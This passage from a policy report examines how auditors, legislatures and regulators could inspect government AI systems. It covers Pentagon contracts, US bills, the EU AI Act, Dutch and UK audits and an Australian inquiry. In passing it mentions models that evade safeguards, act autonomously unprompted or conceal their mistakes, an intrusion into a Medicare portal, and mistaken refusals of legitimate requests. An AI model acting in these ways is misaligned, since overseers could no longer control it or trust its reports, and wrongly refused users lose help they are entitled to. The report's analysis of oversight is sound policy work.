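Biddle gives reasons for doubt. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed time to investigate.

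The documents are therefore good evidence that the Pentagon wanted the phrase, as OpenAI confirms in its own account, but they do not prove that OpenAI accepted it. Publishing the relevant page of the signed contract would probably settle the question. The confusion also shows why an inspector should obtain the signed contract before checking compliance.

Wanting fewer refusals can be reasonable, since a model that won't translate an intercepted threat because the text mentions a bomb is no use to an intelligence analyst. But a refusal rate doesn't distinguish mistaken refusals from correct ones. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 10,000 requests, 80 by mistake and 20 correctly. The vendor could lower the rate from 1% to 0.2% either by fixing all 80 mistakes or by removing all 20 correct refusals and 60 of the mistaken ones. Someone has to read the refused requests to know which happened.

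### The agreements with eight companies

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some early reports counted seven. An official told the Los Angeles Times that some of the companies had active contracts, while others had only agreements, with formal contracts to follow. OpenAI said its part of the announcement referred to its existing deal.

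Michael said the companies' guardrails were negotiable and that the companies viewed them differently, so one company's terms are a poor guide to another's. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with one of the agreements, who said it called for human oversight of missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for use consistent with constitutional rights. If this description is accurate, the agreement sets a standard for how the military uses the system, but the description includes no right for the company to check compliance.

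Hundreds of Google employees had raised this problem the same week, in a letter asking their chief executive to refuse classified work. They warned that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge.

Nvidia and Reflection differ from the other vendors because they make open models, whose internal workings a customer can inspect and modify, as TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* points out. Reflection, however, had not yet released one. An open model could give the Pentagon the white-box access that outside auditors usually lack. But it could also let the Pentagon weaken the model's refusals without the vendor finding out, so the department would need people who can test every modified version.

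Federal policy has mostly moved towards the agency's side. In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It replaced a Biden-era directive centred on civil rights and privacy safeguards (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). An executive order from the same month does not cancel a vendor's own usage rules, but according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), it is likely to make broad bans on military use harder to maintain.

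Some senators were worried about the Pentagon's own oversight. In letters that the Office of Senator Warner (2026) released in March, they complained that the department's January AI strategy did not address governance and disregarded ways to ensure proper legal oversight.

### The rules for civilian contracts

Outside national security systems, the main federal rules on buying AI are in OMB memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025 alongside OMB's rules on using AI. They apply to contracts that agencies put out to bid from about October 2025. Vendors may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies are supposed to negotiate terms that let them regularly monitor a system's performance and risks, and that require the vendor to give notice before adding new AI features. The memorandum leaves the details of record-keeping to each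 contract.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchasing contracts that other agencies can use, proposed a standard AI clause numbered GSAR 552.239-7001. The draft would give the government ownership of what its staff enter into a system and what the system returns. It would also bar suppliers from training models on that material and allow the government to use the system for any lawful purpose. The clause has no force until it is in a contract, and its wording can change before then, so an agency has to check its own contract.

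Owning the records is also not the same as having them. The benefits agency might own every conversation with its assistant and still have to ask the vendor for a copy. Its contract could avoid this with a few specific terms:

- The vendor delivers complete behaviour records every night.
- The vendor may read conversations to find faults, but only for 30 days and only with names removed.
- If the vendor finds a serious fault at another customer, it tells the agency within a week.
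- The vendor gives notice before it blocks a lawful use, except where waiting would put someone in danger.

These terms would give the agency the evidence it needs to answer a claimant's appeal, while the vendor could still look for faults across its customers' deployments. They would cost more than a standard contract, and a small agency might not have the bargaining power to get them.

### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

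A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon more. The bill, S. 5601, was introduced on 29 September 2026, according to the official text cited in The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Vincent (2026) described it in October in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

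The bill would apply to companies that hold or are seeking Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. A company would also need to have spent $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that had. A software firm that builds on another company's model could therefore be covered, but a small supplier would not be, even if errors in its system could have serious consequences.

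The Secretary of Defense would have 180 days to write the detailed regulations. Contractors would have to describe their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and any suspected theft or sabotage. Vincent reports that they would also have to disclose past evasions of safeguards, unprompted autonomous actions and other concerning behaviour. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that the information was still accurate and complete.

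Contractors would have 72 hours to report an acute national security risk, such as the theft of model weights. Accounts differ on a second, seven-day deadline. Vincent describes it as the contractor's deadline for reporting a material weakness or worrying conduct by a model, while The Vanguard USA describes it as the Secretary's deadline for telling Congress about an urgent report. Vincent's version closely matches a press release from Senator Gillibrand's office about an earlier bill of hers, so the two bills may have been confused.

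OpenAI notified Australia of the Medicare intrusion 29 days after its security team had documented it. A seven-day limit on reporting behaviour, like the one in the bill, would have brought that warning forward by about three weeks. The bill itself would have covered the incident only if it created a risk for the Pentagon.

The bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, treats behaviour as a security matter. Banks's October letter to the Pentagon and OMB concentrated on espionage, stolen models and sabotage by employees, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. Companies would probably have to report a model that tried to get round its safeguards, but might not have to report one that left the word "unconfirmed" out of intelligence summaries, although that error could contribute to a bad decision about a target. The companies may also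 be unable to see what their systems do on an isolated network.

Gillibrand's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), covers both vendors and the Pentagon. Contractors would have to report "materially concerning model behavior" within seven days. Before using AI for purposes such as lethal targeting, the Pentagon would need continuous monitoring and logs good enough to support an investigation. It would also have to name an accountable person with the practical ability to stop the system. The bill would do more to produce usable behaviour records than the Banks-Gillibrand bill, because it sets requirements for the Pentagon, which has the conversations.

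The AI INSIGHT Act, a House bill, also treats AI agents as a security matter. It would have CISA help civilian agencies find AI agents on their networks, restrict the agents' access, monitor what they do and shut them off, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

The Banks-Gillibrand bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and was still only a proposal in October. Parts of it could become law through the annual defence bill, which lawmakers were still seeking to change at the end of November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Banks has described a provision for the defence bill that would require AI contractors to report possible insider threats. A related House amendment from June would provide only voluntary guidance (U.S. House, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Any bill that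 has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

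## Auditors, regulators and legislatures outside the agency

Most outside bodies that inspect government agencies received their powers long before any agency used a chatbot. To help a claimant, such a body must be independent of the agency, have a legal right to the records, understand them, and be able to get a fault corrected.

| Body | Independence | Legal access | Technical skill | Power to act |
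|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies | Agency head usually can't block an audit; the president can dismiss them | All agency records; can subpoena other people's documents | Varies by agency | Recommend, publish |
| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Works for Congress | Agency records; vendors' contract records | Has technology specialists | Recommend, publish, sue for records |
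| EU market surveillance authorities, which check products | The AI Act requires it | Documentation, data, logs, sometimes source code | The Act requires it; varies by country | Order fixes or withdrawal |
| Netherlands Court of Audit | Independent of ministers | Government records | Has audited algorithms | Recommend, publish |
| UK National Audit Office | Works for Parliament | Documents of departments and their contractors | Mostly general auditors | Recommend, publish |
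| UK Information Commissioner | Independent regulator | Can compel information about personal data | Data protection | Order changes, fine |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department | What developers agree to give | Strong on advanced models | None |
| Parliamentary committees | Elected politicians | Can call for witnesses and papers | Small staffs | Publicity, new laws |

Skill is the hardest column to fill in, because few of these bodies publish how many AI specialists they employ.

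### Inspectors general and the GAO

A US inspector general works inside a federal agency but outside its normal chain of command. According to the U.S. Code's *Inspectors General*, the agency head supervises the inspector general but may not prevent an audit, an investigation or a subpoena. The U.S. Code's *Authority of Inspector General* also gives inspectors general a right to timely access to all records "available to" the agency that relate to its programmes. Only an act of Congress that expressly names the inspector general can limit this right, so a confidentiality clause in a vendor's contract would not.

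Whether the right covers a vendor's behaviour records depends on what "available" means. If the vendor of the benefits assistant delivers its records to the agency every night, the inspector general can read them there. If the vendor keeps them but the agency has a contractual right to a copy, she has a good argument that they are available. Otherwise she needs a subpoena. The Inspector General Act authorises subpoenas only for documents and data, according to a document published by PEER, a group that supports public employees. She could therefore obtain the conversation in which the assistant quoted the $8,000 limit, but could not make the vendor's engineer explain why the search program returned the old page. A House committee supported a bill to add the power to subpoena testimony (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *IG Subpoena Authority Act*, 2018). The Pentagon's inspector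 general already has that power, but most others do not.

The GAO can demand records from any federal agency and sue if the agency refuses, though it has rarely sued. In 2002 a court dismissed its suit for the records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force, and in 2017 Congress passed a law to strengthen the GAO's right to sue. Its access to vendors' records comes mainly from contracts. Most negotiated federal contracts above a certain value let the GAO examine the contractor's records that directly relate to the contract. But the standard terms do not require a contractor to create records it would not otherwise keep. If a vendor accepted its logging software's defaults and stored no prompts or answers, neither the GAO nor an inspector general could recover them.

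Inspectors general and the GAO have less access in national security work. The Secretary of Defense can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing sensitive operational plans, intelligence and certain other matters if he judges this necessary for national security. The inspector general must then notify Congress of the decision within 30 days. The GAO cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. An AI system that helps to choose military targets could fall under either exception.

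The law also protects an inspector general's access to records much better than it protects her job. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including those at Defense, Veterans Affairs, Labor, and Health and Human Services, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law required. That September a federal judge found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, partly because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again. Their offices still publish audits, but an inspector general deciding whether to examine an AI project the president favours now knows he could easily dismiss her.

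*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a wider change in the same direction. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could no longer protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president in the way it had for 90 years. The president therefore has more control over regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which might investigate a vendor. Only Congress can remove the head of the GAO, so the GAO is probably better placed than these regulators to examine a system that the White House wants to protect.

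### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both the "provider", usually the vendor, and the "deployer", here the agency. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits.

| Duty | Who has it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically |
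| Retention | Both | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| Use | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, suspend it if it poses a serious risk |
| Post-market monitoring | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use |
| Incident reports | Mainly the provider | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days |

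These duties go further than the US rules on federal agencies, which set no retention period for behaviour records. For most systems, though, the Act specifies the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks, but not the fields they must contain. A provider might argue that an event log without the full text of each answer is enough. The six-month minimum is also short for a benefits agency, which could delete the conversation of 14 April in mid-October, while the claimant's appeal was still waiting for a hearing.

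As under the US rules, the benefits assistant might fall outside the high-risk category, because the vendor can argue that it only explains benefits rules and does not evaluate anyone's eligibility.

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can obtain a high-risk system's technical documentation, its training and test data, and the logs under the provider's control. They can demand source code if other methods have proved insufficient and they need it to check compliance. They can also order the provider to correct the system or take it off the market. Their combination of access and power is the strongest in the first table.

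Under the Act as passed in 2024, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality and data protection authorities, can obtain the documentation the Act requires when they need it for their own work. If the documents do not show whether a system discriminates, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. An equality body would need this kind of power if it suspected that a system like the UK's fraud model treated older people unfairly.

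The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a ministry used one model both to summarise intelligence and to answer questions about pensions, the Act would apply only to the pensions work.

Most of these provisions also do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for uses such as benefits, policing and migration from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The 2024 text gives public authorities until August 2030 to make many of the systems they already use comply. The delay gives countries time to hire inspectors and agree technical standards, but the provisions will do little to help a claimant who gets a wrong answer in 2027.

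### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how the Dutch government spends money and runs its services, began auditing algorithms before there was an AI law. It published an audit framework in 2021, and in May 2022 it reported on nine algorithms that government bodies were using. These ranged from simple to complex, and included one for housing benefit applications and one the police used to predict where crime was likely.

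The framework turned existing law and good practice into questions under five headings:

- **Governance and accountability.** Has the organisation written down what the algorithm is for and who is responsible for it?
- **Model and data.** Does it know how well the algorithm works, and has it checked for bias?
- **Privacy.** Does it process personal data lawfully?
- **IT controls.** Can it control who is able to change the algorithm or its data?
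- **Ethics.** Does it treat people fairly, and can it explain the results?

Six of the nine algorithms failed one or more of the basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked their crime prediction system for bias. The Court recommended that agencies document their agreements about algorithms, monitor whether everyone keeps to them, and check the algorithms' design and results for bias. It also treated agencies as responsible for algorithms they had bought from suppliers.

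This is a good precedent because the Court used ordinary audit powers and published its criteria first. An agency could dispute a finding but could not complain that the standard was secret. The audit also covered IT security and what the algorithms did, and an agency could pass one and fail the other.

However, the Court mainly examined whether the agencies had proper controls. An algorithm could meet every basic requirement and still make mistakes. The Court did not grade a random sample of each system's outputs to estimate an error rate. Its results for nine selected systems also cannot show what share of all government algorithms would fail.

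The Court followed up in October 2024 with an inventory of AI at 70 central government organisations. It counted 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the public register of algorithms. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using. The 2022 audit had evidently not led most of the government to keep proper records, although some agencies may have improved the systems the Court had examined.

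### Three British bodies

In the UK, the National Audit Office checks whether departments use public money well. It can obtain the documents it reasonably needs, including some held by contractors, and reports to Parliament. It is not allowed to question the merits of a policy. It could therefore examine whether the benefits assistant's wrong answers wasted money and whether the department had measured them, but not whether the savings limit was fair. It cannot order a department to switch the assistant off. Its influence comes largely from the Public Accounts Committee, which publicly questions senior officials about the office's reports.

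The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law and can demand information, inspect an organisation's processing, order changes and impose fines. It would be the right body to act if the assistant disclosed a neighbour's address, but it would have a much weaker case if the assistant gave everyone the same outdated savings limit, because that answer contains no personal data. National security exemptions also limit its powers.

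The AI Security Institute has the most relevant technical skill but the weakest legal position. It tests advanced models, mainly before release, and has no general duty to inspect what departments do with them. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want to keep the institute as a source of expertise and create a separate regulator. This regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, and suspend services. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, and companies would have a right to challenge decisions.

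That division makes sense, because developers may be more open with testers who cannot punish them. But the ten weaknesses the committee lists are about AI companies. If a department bought a safe model and connected it to an outdated rulebook, it would still answer mainly to the National Audit Office for the result, and the office might not examine that service for years.

### The Australian inquiry

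Australia's federal parliament set up a bipartisan committee on AI in August 2026, and the disclosure of OpenAI's intrusion into the Medicare portal the following month made its work more urgent. In a letter to the prime minister on 12 October, the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relays a report by ABC News, says these experts would have access to company systems. The committee also wanted companies that train models in Australia to give the country's signals intelligence agency early access to new ones.

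The government announced its own plan on 10 November. A new regulator would penalise companies that breached safety duties, refused independent checks or failed to report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would do the assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, notes that the announcement did not include a draft law, a start date or a definition of which companies the plan would cover.

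The committee's final report followed later in November, with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) describes two that would make inspection more practical. Evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a company's systems and activities, which is far more than METR had when it investigated the Hugging Face attack on terms that OpenAI set. If a company had to disclose information about possible unauthorised activity, regulators could not use that information to penalise it, but they could investigate independently and impose penalties based on other evidence. This protection should encourage companies to report early, but a regulator might have to find independent proof of something the company had already admitted.

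The proposal is weaker for companies that train their models abroad, as the largest ones do. The committee suggests these companies could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then depend on inspectors in another country, whose government might not want to share what they found.

Laws that mandate audits of developers, such as Illinois's SB 315, have a similar limit for an agency. An auditor at the developer's offices could find that a model conceals its mistakes or that the company ignores its own safety rules, which an agency could hardly discover by itself. But the auditor would not normally see the agency's rulebook, standing instructions or conversations with claimants, so the agency should treat a good developer audit as evidence about only one part of its system.

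Australia has paid less attention to inspecting the government's own AI. The final report makes recommendations on government decisions and procurement, and calls for a standing parliamentary committee on AI. In the Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*, Parliament's audit committee had earlier recommended a statutory joint committee to oversee the adoption of AI continuously, which would be closer to an inspectorate. Capital Brief reports that the government has also promised a framework to regulate automated decisions within agencies.

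A Senate inquiry into aged care examined two algorithms that help determine how much funding older people get for care at home and how quickly they get it. According to the news aggregator Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, senators from several parties concluded that these tools often underestimate what people need, and the committee called for an immediate change in the law so that clinicians could override them. Unlike an auditor, a committee can hear from people a system has harmed and propose changing the rule itself, but testimony does not show how often the algorithms were wrong.

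### A standard file on every system

Outside inspectors would work faster if they did not have to begin by finding out what a system is. Caputo proposes that every US agency keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system that it relies on in making rules or deciding cases. For the benefits agency, the file would include:

- what the assistant does, and whether a person checks its output
- where its data come from
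- its measured error rates, including rates for different groups
- how it failed in deliberate attempts to break it
- how the agency detects drift, and what triggers a review
- every change to the model, and the reason for it
- which official is responsible
- what the vendor's contract lets the agency inspect, and what it keeps secret

If an update substantially changed outcomes or the reasons behind them, the agency would have to revise the file, give notice and explain the expected effect. Suppose the old model refused 8% of a set of test claims and the new one refused 12% of the same set. Caputo would treat this as close to a change in the eligibility rules, even though nobody had edited the rules themselves.

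In court, judges would presume the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had kept a proper file and obtained an independent audit. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit had missed. This would give agencies a reason to invest in monitoring, and claimants could use the file to make their case. It might also reward agencies for good paperwork, since a judge who cannot assess an error rate may be satisfied simply because the agency reported one.

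Agencies have struggled with files simpler than Caputo's. *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson 2026) describes research which found that many Australian agencies were not properly meeting their duty to report on their use of AI. The Dutch register listed only one system in twenty. Caputo's file is much longer, so an outside body would probably need to check that it existed and was accurate. The file also describes the system as a whole, so the agency would still need behaviour records to show what the assistant told a particular claimant.

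Caputo would adjust the amount of work to what is at stake; a chatbot that answers common questions, for example, poses different risks from a system that refuses benefits. New York's chatbot is a reason to be careful with this distinction, and even a short file on a chatbot should include its error rate.

### Too few people, too late

The most common objection to outside inspection is that there are no inspectors to do it. When the Australian government announced its plan, the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" Caputo says that the GAO and inspectors general would need more technical capacity. The US government's 2025 inventory, which he cites, lists 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. An office that audited nine systems a year, the number covered by the Dutch audit, would need about 49 years to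 audit all the high-impact uses.

Searching a developer's records is a much larger job. The week before it appeared at the Australian inquiry, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents like the Medicare one, Information Age reports. The review was using around 7,000 specialised processors and cost more than US$500,000 a day. An audit office could not do the same with its own equipment, so it would have to check the company's search by sampling or make the company pay for a second search.

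Sampling an agency's own system takes far less staff time. The benefits agency's caseworkers needed 100 hours to grade 1,500 conversations. At that rate, four full-time inspectors, each working about 1,700 hours a year, could grade one such sample from each of 68 systems in a year. They would need additional time to obtain the records and learn each agency's rules, and might have to borrow caseworkers from elsewhere. Still, the shortage of staff is a better reason to run short, regular checks of many systems than to leave inspection to the vendor.

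Outside bodies also tend to get involved after the harm has occurred. Information Age reported that almost 100 pages of the Australian government's messages about the Medicare intrusion became public on 23 November 2026, after a senator asked for them. The release came 157 days after the intrusion and 60 days after the government announced it. The documents showed who had known what, but they came out too late to help anyone respond.

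This objection is right about emergencies, because only the agency or the vendor can switch the assistant off within minutes of it reading out someone's address. It is less convincing for slow faults. Michigan's fraud system made false accusations for almost two years, so an inspector who came once a year could have found the problem in time to prevent many of them. Inspectors can also come sooner in response to an event. The UK committee wants a material change in a system to trigger a reassessment, and the EU's incident reports should give regulators a similar prompt. Experts who work permanently inside a company would be quickest of all, but after a few years they might find it harder to criticise the staff they work alongside.

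### Political direction and limits on the inspectors

An outside inspector may be independent of the agency but not of the politicians who run the government. David Pocock, an independent senator on the Australian committee, said the prime minister's office had marked up the committee's October letter before it was sent. The news agency AAP, which saw the marked copy, reported in the Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) that a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some passages. The committee's two chairs, from the government and the opposition, insisted that it was working independently.

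The markings show that the office commented on the draft, but not that the committee weakened a recommendation as a result. Comparing the draft with the final letter would show what changed. The episode is still awkward because the committee was advising the prime minister about an incident that his own government had been slow to detect and pass on.

Political control could also let officials use inspection to punish companies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the US government has gained wide power over AI developers without clear limits on how it acts. It cites export controls that the administration imposed on a leading AI company with little justification, and a threat by Emil Michael, a senior official, to use them again on a company that does not "cooperate". No statute sets the threshold for such sanctions. The government need not publish its reasons, so a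 company has little to challenge in court. A president could call a model dangerous when he really objected to the political views in its answers. The institute considers this a threat to free speech, because people use AI to express themselves.

This is a strong argument against letting officials ban models at their discretion. It has less force against inspecting systems that the government itself uses, since a benefits assistant's records belong to a public service and the inspector's findings are about the agency's conduct. The two powers can overlap, however, because an inspector who obtained a vendor's internal records while auditing the benefits agency could pass them to officials in a dispute with that vendor, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic.

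A law could reduce this risk by specifying which records an inspector may demand and for what purpose, and by forbidding anyone to use them for any other purpose. The inspector would publish her criteria beforehand, as the Dutch auditors did, and give written reasons for any order to halt a system. The vendor could appeal to a court. In an emergency, the order would take effect immediately, so that the vendor could not keep a dangerous system running during the appeal.
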